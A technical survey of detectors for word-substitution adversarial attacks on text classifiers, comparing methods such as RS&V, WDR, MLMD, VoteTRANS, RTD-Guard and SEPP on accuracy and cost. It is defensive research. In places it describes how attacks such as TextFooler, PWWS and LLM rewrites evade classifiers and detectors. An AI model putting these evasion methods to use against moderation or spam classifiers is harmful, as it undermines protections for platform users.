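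The second attempt treated each prompt as a single point. The researchers trained a small CNN to recognise which of four collections a harmless prompt came from, and computed LID from its representation of the whole prompt. The average LID was now 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones. The complete detector also measures how sharply the numbers representing the words change direction from one word to the next. It was 99.2% accurate on about 2,500 prompts, and around 90% accurate when its last step was trained without adversarial examples.

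These figures are weak evidence about small edits. The harmless and adversarial prompts came from different collections, so they probably also differed in topic, length and style, and the CNN's representation of a harmless prompt from a fifth collection might have been just as unusual. The representation also came from this separate CNN rather than the model under attack. If changing a few words causes an error in the attacked model, the change must alter something inside that model, but it may alter little inside another.

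## Altering the input and watching the answer

A detector that has no access to the classifier's internal numbers can still make its own clean counterpart from the input. It changes some of the words, keeps the rest and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same.

Nearly all the words of an adversarial text come from the original and still support the right label, which helps the defender here. The wrong answer depends on a few substitutes, and changing one of them may be enough to restore the right answer. The classifier's answer to the clean original should stay the same when a few words are changed, so this test can also tell the two versions apart, which a similarity score can't do.

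### Why an adversarial text should be less stable

Most word-substitution attacks replace one word at a time and stop once the answer changes, so the altered text contains at least one word that would restore the right answer if changed back. The detector is given neither the position of that word nor the original word, but substituting a similar word may work just as well. *CHECKHARD* (Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues, 2022) reports that 49.7% of the adversarial texts made from SST-2, a collection of short sentences from film reviews, had only one changed word, so undoing that change would recover the original text.

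Classifiers usually tolerate small changes to clean texts. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* describes an experiment that used TextFooler to alter 1,000 AG News items to fool a CNN, then masked random words in both the originals and the altered versions. With 40% of the words masked, the CNN still labelled over 90% of the clean items correctly, and it now labelled about half of the adversarial ones correctly too. Replacing words with random synonyms worked better than masking them because it kept more of the meaning.

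Sometimes, however, the clean original is less stable than the adversarial text. *VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) describes a clean review sentence, "your children will be occupied for 72 minute", that a classifier correctly labelled negative. Replacing one word changed the label to positive in 29 of 39 versions. After an attack changed "children" to "child" and "minute" to "minutes", only 1 of 42 variants of the altered sentence received a different label. Such fragile originals made up 4.4% of the one-sentence reviews and 1.2% of the IMDB reviews in the test sets.

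Clean texts that the classifier gets wrong are a bigger problem. CHECKHARD reports the same instability in them as in adversarial texts. Most tests leave these texts out, but an operator can't, so the detector would raise more false alarms in use than in those tests.

### Replacing many words at random

Randomized substitution and vote (RS&V), the method from the 2021 paper with the masking experiment, works in four steps:

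1. Collect synonyms for each word of the input from WordNet and from its nearest neighbours among word vectors, skipping very common words.
2. Make 25 copies of the input. In each copy, replace a random 60% of the words with random synonyms (80% for long film reviews).
3. Run the classifier on every copy and add up the scores it gives to each label.
4. Flag the input if the label with the highest total differs from the classifier's answer for the input itself.

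If *g(y, zᵢ)* is the score that label *y* gets for copy *zᵢ*, RS&V flags the input *z* when

*f(z) ≠ argmax Σ g(y, zᵢ)*, with the sum over all copies and the maximum over all labels.

The copies don't have to read well. In one example, the CNN labelled a news item about a security flaw in tabbed browsing "Sci/Tech" with 99.0% confidence. After TextFooler altered the item, the CNN labelled it "World" with 54.2% confidence. One of the copies begins "Tabbed seek mistakes Detected" and describes a flaw that "blue users at risk". But the replacements broke up the combination of words that had misled the CNN, and the vote returned "Sci/Tech" with 93.6% confidence.

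RS&V makes many copies because a single one could lose the meaning by chance. Its accuracy levelled off at about ten copies. The vote also supplies a corrected label. On IMDB reviews with BERT as the target, five attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 91.9% to an average of 14.6%, and RS&V's corrected labels raised it to 88.7%, while accuracy on clean reviews stayed at about 92%. The average F1 score for detection was 96.5%, compared with 91.8% for FGWS, the detector that replaces rare words. The random choices make it harder for an attacker who knows about the detector to evade it.

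### Hiding one word at a time

Random replacement shows that a text is unstable but not which words are responsible. Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, hide each word in turn and record how the classifier reacts. They call their measure the word-level differential reaction (WDR). It uses logits, the scores that a classifier computes for each label before converting them into probabilities. If *y* is the classifier's answer for the whole text and *z∖i* is the text with word *i* hidden, then

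*WDR(i) = logit of y for z∖i − highest logit of any other label for z∖i*.

The result is the current answer's remaining lead when the word is hidden. A negative result means that hiding the word changes the answer.

Mosca and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film "the worst trash I have ever seen" and "a sick joke". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier's answer went from negative to positive.

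| Word hidden in the original | Lead of "negative" | Word hidden in the altered review | Lead of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | None | 4.02 |
| worst | 3.43 | tough | −3.64 |
| sick | 6.76 | silly | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | absolutely | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | realized | 2.43 |

Hiding either substitute reverses the answer on the altered review, while the answer on the original stays firmly negative even with "worst" hidden. The answer on the altered review is also more sensitive to hiding words that the attack did not change. Hiding "absolutely" shrinks the lead of "positive" from 4.02 to 0.79.

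The detector sorts these numbers and passes them to a learning algorithm, which needs examples of adversarial texts to train on. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 3,000 IMDB reviews, half of them altered by PWWS to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On other reviews of the same kind, it caught 95.2% of the adversarial texts and wrongly flagged 10.5% of the clean ones. Without retraining, it had an F1 score of 94.2% against TextFooler and 88.0% against BAE.

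On one-sentence reviews altered by PWWS, F1 fell to 74.1%. The detector still caught 85% of the altered reviews, so many of the errors were false alarms. In a short clean sentence, a single word often expresses the whole opinion, so hiding it can legitimately change the answer.

### Refilling the gaps

A hidden word leaves a gap, and a text with a gap isn't ordinary English. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, fill it. Their detector, MLMD, hides each word in turn and asks a language model, normally RoBERTa, for the three words most likely to fit there. For an input of *n* words, that gives *3n* complete texts, each with at most one word changed. The detection score is the share of them that get the same label as the input:

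*S(z) = (number of refilled texts with the label f(z)) / 3n*.

MLMD flags the input if this share falls below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. Setting it this way requires labelled adversarial texts but only has to be done once.

Clean texts score close to 1, and the threshold must be close to 1 too. Suppose an attack changes 6 words of a 43-word news item, and only refilling those words can change the answer. At most 18 of the 129 refilled texts get a different label, so the score can't fall below 0.86. For a 215-word film review with 12 changed words, the lowest possible score is 0.94. Real scores can be lower because other words also matter, as "absolutely" did in the review above.

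Against texts that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, MLMD was 98.3% accurate on AG News, compared with 97.0% for WDR. On IMDB they were nearly equal, with MLMD at 94.6% and WDR at 94.8%. MLMD's clearest advantage was on the short SST-2 sentences, where it reached 90.1% and WDR 79.0%. But its accuracy on SST-2 was only 83.7% against PWWS, and it was lower still when the target was a CNN or another older network.

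Zhang and colleagues argue that refilling the gaps moves an adversarial text back among ordinary texts, where a clean text already was. But when they left the gaps empty, accuracy on AG News fell by only one to five percentage points. This suggests that most of the signal comes from removing the attacker's words rather than from refilling the gaps.

### Letting synonyms vote

VoteTRANS also works through the text word by word, but it tries many synonyms for each word and lets them vote. It needs no training and no threshold:

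1. Take an existing attack program, such as PWWS, as a source of substitutes.
2. For each word of the input, make one copy of the text for every substitute that the program allows.
3. Run the classifier on these copies and count the labels.
4. Flag the input as soon as the copies for any one word favour a different label, or tie. If this never happens, treat the input as clean.

The researchers' example is a news item about "a project to test wireless public transport", which a CNN correctly labelled Sci/Tech. PWWS changed "test" to "tryout", and the label stayed the same. The label also stayed the same when PWWS replaced "wireless" with "tuner" or "radio", and changed to Business only with "radiocommunication".

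In the altered item, VoteTRANS replaces "project" with "plan" and then with "task", and the CNN classifies both versions as Business. It then replaces "radiocommunication" with "radio" and then with "wireless", and the CNN classifies both versions as Sci/Tech. Both votes for that word go against Business, so VoteTRANS flags the item. It doesn't have to reconstruct the original, since "tryout" is still in place when it flags the item.

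Nguyen-Son and colleagues compared VoteTRANS with WDR and FGWS on 14 combinations of classifier, data set and attack. VoteTRANS had an average F1 score of 93.0%, against 85.4% for WDR and 77.5% for FGWS. The test favoured VoteTRANS in two ways. VoteTRANS drew its substitutes from the same attack that had altered the texts, and the other two detectors had been prepared on only one of the 14 combinations. When VoteTRANS used the PWWS attack for every combination, it still averaged 91.4%.

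The other advantage was a second classifier, RoBERTa or a similar model, which labelled every copy in the main tests and whose votes counted as much as the target's. If the two models consistently disagree about a text, the vote ties and VoteTRANS flags it. This happens in the example as early as "project", where the CNN predicts Business twice and RoBERTa predicts Sci/Tech twice. The headline figure therefore reflects disagreement between classifiers as well as instability.

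Detection still works well using instability alone. On AG News items that PWWS had altered to fool a CNN, F1 was 96.5% with RoBERTa and 95.2% without it. With substitutes from other attack programs and no RoBERTa, F1 was between 88.1% and 94.6%, except for one program, where it was far lower.

Detection is again weakest on short texts. On one-sentence film reviews altered by BAE, VoteTRANS had an F1 score of 79.1%, but only 65.5% when it took its substitutes from PWWS, slightly below WDR's 68.5%. PWWS uses a fixed list of synonyms, which may contain nothing close to the original word for a substitute that BAE chose by context.

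An attacker could try to remove the instability by changing more words after the answer flips. Nguyen-Son and colleagues let PWWS keep changing words until the CNN was at least 90% confident in its wrong answer. On AG News, WDR's F1 score fell to 25.0%, while VoteTRANS still scored 79.2%. However, PWWS produced only 19 such texts, so these figures are rough. On IMDB, the lead of VoteTRANS over WDR also grew as the required confidence rose, from 4.2 to 18.4 points.

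### How far the representation moves

An operator with access to the classifier's internal numbers can watch those instead of the answer. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, represent a text by the average of the numbers that the classifier's last hidden layer computes for its words. If *e(z)* is this average for the input and *e(z∖i)* the average with word *i* masked, the sensitivity to that word is

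*sᵢ = 1 − cos(e(z), e(z∖i))*.

GPS ranks the words by gradient, a measure of how strongly a small change in the numbers representing a word would affect the classifier's error. It then masks the top 20 words one at a time and records each word's sensitivity and importance, in the order the words appear in the text. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples, uses these two sequences to classify the text as adversarial or not.

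Masking a word moved adversarial texts about 1.9 times as far as clean ones, with an average sensitivity of 0.028 against 0.014. The ratio was almost the same when Tuck and Verma masked random words. This fits the WDR example, where the altered review reacted strongly to losing a word the attack hadn't changed. An attack seems to destabilize the whole text, not just the words it replaced, but about one experiment in nine showed no increase in sensitivity.

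GPS averaged 88.5% accuracy with gradient ranking and 77.5% with random words across all 18 combinations of data set, classifier and attack. The random version also gave every chosen word the same importance score, so losing that information may explain part of the gap. Accuracy was lowest, at 75.5%, on IMDB reviews that BERT-Attack had altered to fool DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT.

GPS's performance also depends on the attacks it trains on. Its F1 score against BERT-Attack was 83.9% after training on TextFooler, but only 64.9% after training on DeepWordBug, which misspells words.

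### Choosing which words to mask

Checking every word takes a lot of computation, and averaging over all words weakens the signal. If a detector could guess which words the attacker put in, it could mask only those and run the classifier once more.

GradMask, a detector from 2022, uses gradients to make this guess and then measures the change in the classifier's confidence. Zhu and colleagues point out that the attacker chose words that mattered for the right label, but the detector can only measure which words matter for the label the classifier now gives, which is wrong in an adversarial text. In a clean text, the most important words are often the ones that carry the meaning, such as the adjectives in a review.

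Their own detector, RTD-Guard, doesn't ask what matters to the classifier. It looks for words that seem out of place:

1. ELECTRA's discriminator, which learned to recognise replaced words in ordinary text, gives every word or piece of a word a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five with the highest probabilities.
3. It runs the target classifier on the input and on the masked copy.
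4. It flags the input if the classifier's confidence in its first answer has changed too much.

With *y* for the first answer and *zᵐ* for the masked copy, the detection score is

*S(z) = (p(y | z) − p(y | zᵐ))²*.

The default threshold is 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3. A larger change always gives a larger square, so squaring doesn't affect how the detector ranks texts, and the AUC would be the same without it.

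In the "hoax battalion leiter" example, the attack changed the classifier's label from Sci/Tech, which was correct, to World, with a confidence of 0.54. After masking, the classifier gave Sci/Tech a probability of 0.96, leaving at most 0.04 for World. The score is therefore at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

RTD-Guard can work without finding every substitute. In a sports item about a cycling race, the attack had replaced eleven words, and the classifier labelled the result Sci/Tech. RTD-Guard masked five of them, wholly or in part, and left oddities such as "gold decorating" in place. This was enough for the classifier to label the item Sports again, with a confidence of 0.98.

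In the March 2026 comparison, RTD-Guard's AUC was between 0.965 and 0.989, the highest of any detector in 11 of the 12 combinations of data set and attack. On IMDB reviews altered by TF-adj, WDR beat both RTD-Guard and RDE. The table shows the share of adversarial texts that each of the three detectors discussed here caught at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Data set | Attack | WDR | GradMask | RTD-Guard |
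|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 96.5% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| AG News | PWWS | 94.2% | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| AG News | BAE | 91.4% | 90.6% | 98.1% |
| AG News | TF-adj | 94.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 97.6% | 95.7% | 98.5% |
| IMDB | PWWS | 92.5% | 91.3% | 98.1% |
| IMDB | BAE | 95.9% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| IMDB | TF-adj | 98.2% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 98.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
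| Yelp | PWWS | 94.5% | 94.8% | 97.6% |
| Yelp | BAE | 96.6% | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| Yelp | TF-adj | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three are close on TextFooler, and RTD-Guard's lead is largest on AG News items altered by BAE.

GradMask masked only one word in most of these tests, or two against TF-adj, because those settings worked best for it. When Zhu and colleagues had both detectors mask more words, GradMask's F1 score dropped and RTD-Guard's held steady or improved. The drop came mainly from false alarms, because the more words GradMask masks in a clean review, the more of the opinion it removes. RTD-Guard tends to mask names and connecting words in clean texts, and these seldom affect the label.

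Which words the detector alters matters much more than how it alters them. On AG News, Zhu and colleagues also tried deleting the suspicious words, replacing them with a marker for unknown words, and refilling their positions with a language model. No variant changed the AUC by more than 0.013, which agrees with the small effect of refilling in MLMD.

The tests of RTD-Guard leave out one-sentence texts, on which WDR, MLMD and VoteTRANS all did worst. Five masks cover about a ninth of a typical AG News item but a quarter of a 20-word review. Five may be too many for a review that short, because masking them might remove the opinion from clean reviews too.

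### What the extra calls cost

Each altered copy requires another call to the classifier. The table gives the approximate number of calls for a text of average length, including the call for the input itself. The VoteTRANS figures are measured averages and include calls to RoBERTa. The times are from Zhu and colleagues, who ran several of the detectors on 2,444 news items. The classifier alone took 8.9 seconds.

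| Detector | Calls per AG News item | Calls per IMDB review | Time for 2,444 news items | Access or examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 2 | 2 | 35 s | Confidence |
| FGWS | 2 | 2 | 78 s | Confidence, some adversarial texts for tuning |
| GradMask | 2 | 2 | 168 s | Gradients |
| GPS | 21 | 21 | – | Gradients, internal numbers, adversarial texts |
| RS&V | 26 | 26 | – | Scores for each label |
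| WDR | 44 | 216 | 384 s | Scores for each label, adversarial texts |
| MLMD | 130 | 646 | – | Labels, adversarial texts for the threshold |
| VoteTRANS | 216 | 1,151 | – | Labels |

Running time depends on more than the number of calls. GradMask makes as few calls as RTD-Guard but took almost five times as long, because it has to compute gradients. WDR, the slowest detector in the timed test, took about 0.16 seconds per news item, which would be fast enough for a small website. The difference between 2 calls and 44 would matter much more to a service that pays for each call or handles millions of texts a day. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

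VoteTRANS is slower in practice than its average times suggest. It stops at the first suspicious word, so it finishes quickly on adversarial texts and slowly on clean ones, which it must check to the end. With RoBERTa as a supporting model, it took 0.37 seconds to check an adversarial IMDB review and 17.5 seconds to check a clean one. The averages come from tests in which half the texts were adversarial, while most texts on a real site are clean.

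Zhu and colleagues left VoteTRANS out of their accuracy comparison because they judged that it needed too much computation at that scale. But when Nguyen-Son and colleagues checked only the most important 12% of the words in each news item, VoteTRANS needed 32 calls instead of 216, and its F1 score fell from 96.5% to 93.9%. For IMDB reviews, checking 5% of the words took 61 calls and lowered F1 from 95.4% to 94.7%. These counts seem to leave out the calls that rank the words, about one per word. Even with those added, this reduced version needs less than twice as many calls as WDR, which Zhu and colleagues did include.

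The omission matters because VoteTRANS may be the more accurate detector. Both papers report F1 scores for BERT in four of the same settings. Against PWWS, VoteTRANS scored 97.4% on both IMDB and Yelp and 94.6% on AG News, while RTD-Guard scored 93.0%, 95.2% and 94.6%. Against TextFooler on Yelp, VoteTRANS scored 97.4% and RTD-Guard 95.8%. However, the two groups used different samples of texts, and VoteTRANS used a second classifier and advance knowledge of the attack, so a direct test could turn out differently.

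## Comparing the answers of several classifiers

Most detectors that alter the input run one classifier on many altered copies of a text. A detector can also run several classifiers on the text as received. It doesn't have the clean original for comparison, so it compares one classifier's answer with the others' instead.

Comparing the answers of several classifiers measures similarity between predictions instead of texts. The attack on the *Caddyshack II* review used "hand" and "genius" because they misled one particular CNN. A classifier with a different structure may depend on other words and still label the review correctly. The disagreement between the two classifiers then exposes the altered text, even if its wording looks normal.

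A short calculation shows what makes a good second classifier. Take a task with two labels and originals that the target classifier labels correctly. Let *t* be the share of adversarial texts that also fool the second classifier, and *e* its error rate on the originals. If a detector flags every disagreement, it catches *1 − t* of the adversarial texts and wrongly flags *e* of the clean ones, so

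*true positive rate − false positive rate = 1 − t − e*.

The formula doesn't include the overlap in wording. The second classifier has to be accurate on clean texts and have different weaknesses from the target classifier.

### How SEPP works

SEPP (similarity estimation of predicted probabilities) is the 2021 detector from which the *Caddyshack II* example comes. Nguyen-Son and colleagues compared the CNN with a BiLSTM and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The detector works in four steps:

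1. Run the target classifier and note the label *c* that it chooses.
2. For each other classifier, take the absolute difference between its probability for *c* and the target's.
3. Count the classifiers that choose a different label.
4. Feed the differences and the count to a small neural network, which has learned from labelled examples to tell adversarial texts from clean ones.

If *p(c)* is the target's probability for its chosen label and *pᵢ(c)* that of classifier *i*, the differences are

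*dᵢ = |p(c) − pᵢ(c)|*.

For the film review, *c* is "negative" before the attack and "positive" after it.

| Classifier | Probability of "negative", original | Difference from the CNN | Probability of "positive", altered review | Difference from the CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (target) | 0.87 | – | 0.68 | – |
| BiLSTM | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
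| XLNet | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

After the attack, the number of classifiers that disagree with the CNN rises from zero to four. The smallest difference after the attack is twice the largest difference before it.

SEPP can also correct the label by averaging the other four classifiers' probabilities, which gives "negative" a probability of 0.78 here. If operators don't know which of their classifiers an attacker has targeted, another small network predicts it with over 90% accuracy.

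### How much SEPP adds to a plain vote

A simpler detector combines the answers of the same five classifiers by voting and presumably flags a text when the result differs from the target's answer. The vote can average the probabilities or count the labels. The table shows how accurately each method detected texts altered by PWWS, with and without reused replacements.

| Data set and target | Replacements | SEPP | Averaged probabilities | Majority of labels |
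|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | Reused | 96.3% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | Reused | 97.6% | 96.7% | 95.2% |
| AG News, CNN | Reused | 94.3% | 94.8% | 92.9% |
| AG News, BiLSTM | Reused | 96.8% | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| IMDB, CNN | Not reused | 89.6% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | Not reused | 89.8% | 88.6% | 89.0% |
| AG News, CNN | Not reused | 92.7% | 91.9% | 94.4% |
| AG News, BiLSTM | Not reused | 95.9% | 96.6% | 95.2% |

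All three methods still work when replacements are not reused, whereas detectors that learn from the wording then do little better than guessing. But SEPP's lead over the vote is small. With reused replacements and the CNN as the target, SEPP judged about 50 more of the 3,316 IMDB test texts correctly than the majority vote, which is probably a real gain. Without reuse, there were only about 210 test texts, so its lead of half a percentage point amounts to one text. On AG News, one of the two votes beat SEPP every time, but never by more than about two texts.

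The vote also dropped, from 94.8% to 89.1%, on the texts without reused replacements. Memorised replacement pairs can't explain this drop, because none of the vote's classifiers had trained on adversarial texts. These texts were probably harder, perhaps because PWWS had to use cruder synonyms that confused more of the classifiers.

Nguyen-Son and colleagues also tested parts of SEPP separately, measuring how often the corrected label was right. On altered IMDB reviews, the count of disagreements alone gave 94.1%, the differences alone 93.4%, and both together 94.0%, so adding the differences to the count did not help. Because the count is already close to a vote, an operator with no adversarial texts to train on loses little by using the vote.

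### When both classifiers are wrong

In a task with two labels, two classifiers that are both wrong agree with each other, so a count of disagreements misses the text. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, also compare how the classifiers spread their probabilities. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities that two classifiers give to the labels, it is

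*D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)*.

The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The detector flags a text if the two labels differ or if the divergence reaches a threshold. Dong and colleagues set the threshold without using adversarial texts. They chose the value that best separated clean texts the target got wrong from those it got right.

In one of their examples, an attack paraphrased a favourable film review as "a delightful childish trifle that can bring laughter and a smile". Both a CNN and an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, labelled it negative. But the CNN gave "negative" a probability of 0.966 and the LSTM only 0.681, so

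*D = 0.966 ln(0.966 / 0.681) + 0.034 ln(0.034 / 0.319) ≈ 0.26*.

The threshold was 0.111, so the detector flagged the review although it had fooled both classifiers.

The extra test catches many more adversarial texts but also raises many more false alarms. The "false positive rate" that Dong and colleagues report is the share of flagged texts that were clean. The table, which covers TextFooler attacks on the CNN, converts this to the usual rate, the share of clean texts that were flagged, assuming equal numbers of adversarial and clean texts.

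| Texts | Caught by disagreement alone | Clean texts flagged | Caught with the KL test | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News items | 62% | 6% | 95% | 28% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 41% | 8% | 67% | 43% |
| IMDB reviews | 77% | 8% | 89% | 21% |

On news items, the increase in detections seems worth the extra false positives. On IMDB reviews, the detection rate and the false positive rate rise by about the same amount, and on one-sentence reviews the false positive rate rises faster. A classifier can be unsure about a short clean sentence for good reasons, but the KL test counts that uncertainty as evidence of an attack.

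The pair of classifiers is harder to attack than either one alone. Dong and colleagues modified the TextBugger attack to target low divergence as well. On IMDB, it succeeded 66.3% of the time against the CNN alone and 96.6% against the LSTM alone, but only 6.5% against the two together. A second classifier protects less when it is built much like the first. Against an LSTM paired with a BiLSTM, the attack succeeded 43.8% of the time.

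### Attacks that transfer

An adversarial text transfers if it also fools a classifier other than the one it was made for. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested transfer among 63 classifiers in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. When the PWWS attack altered news items to fool a CNN, those items also fooled BERT and its relatives only 16.9% of the time. Items altered to fool BERT and its relatives also fooled the CNN 34.8% of the time, so a stronger model such as BERT is a better check on a weaker one such as a CNN than the reverse.

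Tokenization, the way a model splits text into units, had the most effect on whether a text made to fool one classifier also fooled another. Texts made for classifiers that read whole words fooled other word-based classifiers roughly 40% to 50% of the time, but they fooled classifiers that read single characters only about 22% of the time. An operator choosing a second classifier could therefore start with one that splits text differently from the first.

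Short adversarial texts transfer more easily from one classifier to another. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) tested a BiLSTM and BERT, each on texts altered to fool the other. The models correctly labelled 77% to 83% of the altered IMDB reviews, but only 59% to 69% of the shorter SST-2 sentences.

Attackers can also look for word replacements that transfer between classifiers. Yuan and colleagues attacked six classifiers at once and distilled the results into a list of replacements that work on many models. Applied to AG News items without querying the target, these replacements fooled the 63 classifiers 69.0% of the time on average, about as often as PWWS did with 176 queries per text. However, the attack could change up to 30% of the words, and it succeeded only 33.0% of the time against BERT. A few texts fooled all 63 classifiers,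 including one in which "contract" replaced "cut" in a sentence about NASA's budget. Adding more classifiers of these kinds to a vote would not have exposed that text.

### Why not just use the strongest classifier?

In Nguyen-Son and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa alone labelled 96.5% of the clean IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 88.8% for the CNN. SEPP, which combines five classifiers including these two, reached 96.6%. On altered reviews, a version of SEPP with only the CNN and RoBERTa did better than the full one (95.7% against 94.0%). An operator who can run RoBERTa on every review has little reason to keep using the CNN's labels. Comparing the two models' labels may still provide useful evidence of an attack, for example when deciding whether to suspend an account.

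But other classifiers help least when attackers target the operator's best model, as they will once that model gives the answers. When Nguyen-Son and colleagues used TextFooler against BERT on SST-2, BERT's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 2.3%. SEPP, now with a different set of classifiers, raised it to only 63.4%, compared with 58.0% for averaging the probabilities and 43.2% for a majority vote. The percentages suggest a test of about 88 sentences, so SEPP's lead over averaging is around five sentences. The weak recovery fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that adversarial texts transfer more readily from BERT to simpler models than the reverse. Short sentences weaken the recovery further.

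This method takes a moderate amount of computation. Five classifiers need five calls per text, whatever its length, while detectors that check every word need far more. Training, storing and updating five models for the same task is the larger burden. Dong and colleagues suggest making extra classifiers with little effort by slightly varying the architecture or the training data, but their own result for the LSTM and the BiLSTM shows the risk of making only slight changes.

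It is hard to say how these detectors would rank today. The March 2026 comparison by Zhu and colleagues includes no detector built on several classifiers, and SEPP's detection scores are for attacks on a CNN and a BiLSTM, not on BERT.

### Large language models as a second opinion

A large language model can label a text from a written instruction, so an operator doesn't have to train a second classifier. Small edits rarely fool recent models. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B against PromptAttack, an earlier method that makes changes such as typos and synonym swaps. The attack succeeded at most 1.15% of the time on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. If such an edit fools an older classifier, GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B would probably still label the text correctly.

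Sultana and colleagues also had language models work out why the target classifier had chosen its label and rewrite the message accordingly. These rewrites differ from their originals by much more than a few words. Those that fooled the target also fooled other classifiers 68% to 100% of the time. A language model asked directly whether a message was adversarial missed 92% to 100% of the rewrites. Some of the rewritten hate speech had become milder, so the other classifiers may have changed their labels partly because the meaning had changed.

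*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-Reasoner to look for signs of tampering and clean the text before GPT-3.5-turbo labels it. This lowered PromptAttack's average success rate from 37.3% to 24.2% on three short-text tasks, and from 38.7% to 30.1% on IMDB. That is a modest gain for a reasoning model. Guan and colleagues compared the method only with no defence, so they didn't test whether DeepSeek-Reasoner's own label would have been a better check.

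In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), a language model writes new versions of the input with the same meaning, and several classifiers label each one. The method treats a version as more predictable when its probabilities vary less between classifiers, and a classifier as more capable when its probabilities vary less between versions.

The modern method most similar to SEPP was designed to detect ordinary mistakes. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measure how improbable one language model's answer is according to another. Their score is the answer's perplexity under the second model, which for a single-token answer is 1 divided by the probability that model assigns to it. For the *Caddyshack II* review, with the BiLSTM as the second model, the score would rise from 1/0.95, or about 1.1, to 1/0.11, or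 about 9. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the score predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model did not have to be more capable than the first. Gorbett and Jana did not test the score on adversarial texts.

Comparing classifiers' answers works only if the models make different mistakes, and large language models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

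Correlated mistakes also weaken voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A detector could flag a text on a single dissenting answer, because it doesn't need to know which model is right. But with 15 models, some will also dissent when the target is right, so flagging every dissent would raise many false alarms.

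## When a small edit rightly changes the answer

Replacing "good" with "bad" or adding a "not" can reverse the meaning of a review while leaving nearly every word in place, and a classifier that then changes its answer is correct. Most of these comparisons use a changed answer as a warning sign, which assumes that the edit left the correct answer unchanged. Two nearly identical texts with different labels are therefore not enough to show an attack.

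### Edits meant to change the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise 2,500 IMDB reviews so that positive ones became negative and negative ones became positive. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Two people worked on every review, for about five minutes each, and the researchers got one usable revision for 2,440 of them.

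Some edits were simple, as when one worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Other edits were subtler, such as changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", or putting "deep" and "realistic" in sarcastic quotation marks. When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed had an average Jaccard similarity of only about 0.26. There are evidently many ways to reverse a review, so a detector couldn't recognise them all from a list of antonyms.

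Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts do similar work. A contrast set is a group of slightly edited versions of a test text, usually with a different correct label. The experts wrote these edits without using a classifier, so that the edits would not be tailored to one model's weaknesses. For film reviews, they used the same 488 test reviews as Kaushik and colleagues.

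One example in the contrast sets is a 35-word review by someone who was "extremely tolerant" during a film and felt "quite sick" by the end. The edited version replaces "tolerant" with "amused" and "sick" with "happy". That changes 5.7% of the words, about the same share as the 5.4% that TextFooler changed in Guo and colleagues' attacks on IMDB reviews. The three-word Jaccard similarity is 0.69, compared with an estimated 0.72 for those attacks. Other edits in the sets are larger, but this one shows that the size of an edit can't separate an attack from a genuine change of opinion.

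The table shows how accurately several classifiers labelled the originals and the edited versions. The first two are older methods that use weighted word counts.

| Classifier | Who made the edits | Originals | Edited versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Crowd workers | 84.3% | 42.8% |
| Support vector machine | Crowd workers | 87.8% | 60.9% |
| BiLSTM | Crowd workers | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| BERT | Crowd workers | 93.2% | 88.3% |
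| BERT, also trained on 1,707 revised reviews | Crowd workers | 93.2% | 93.9% |
| BERT | Experts | 93.8% | 84.2% |
| *People* | Experts | 94.3% | 93.9% |

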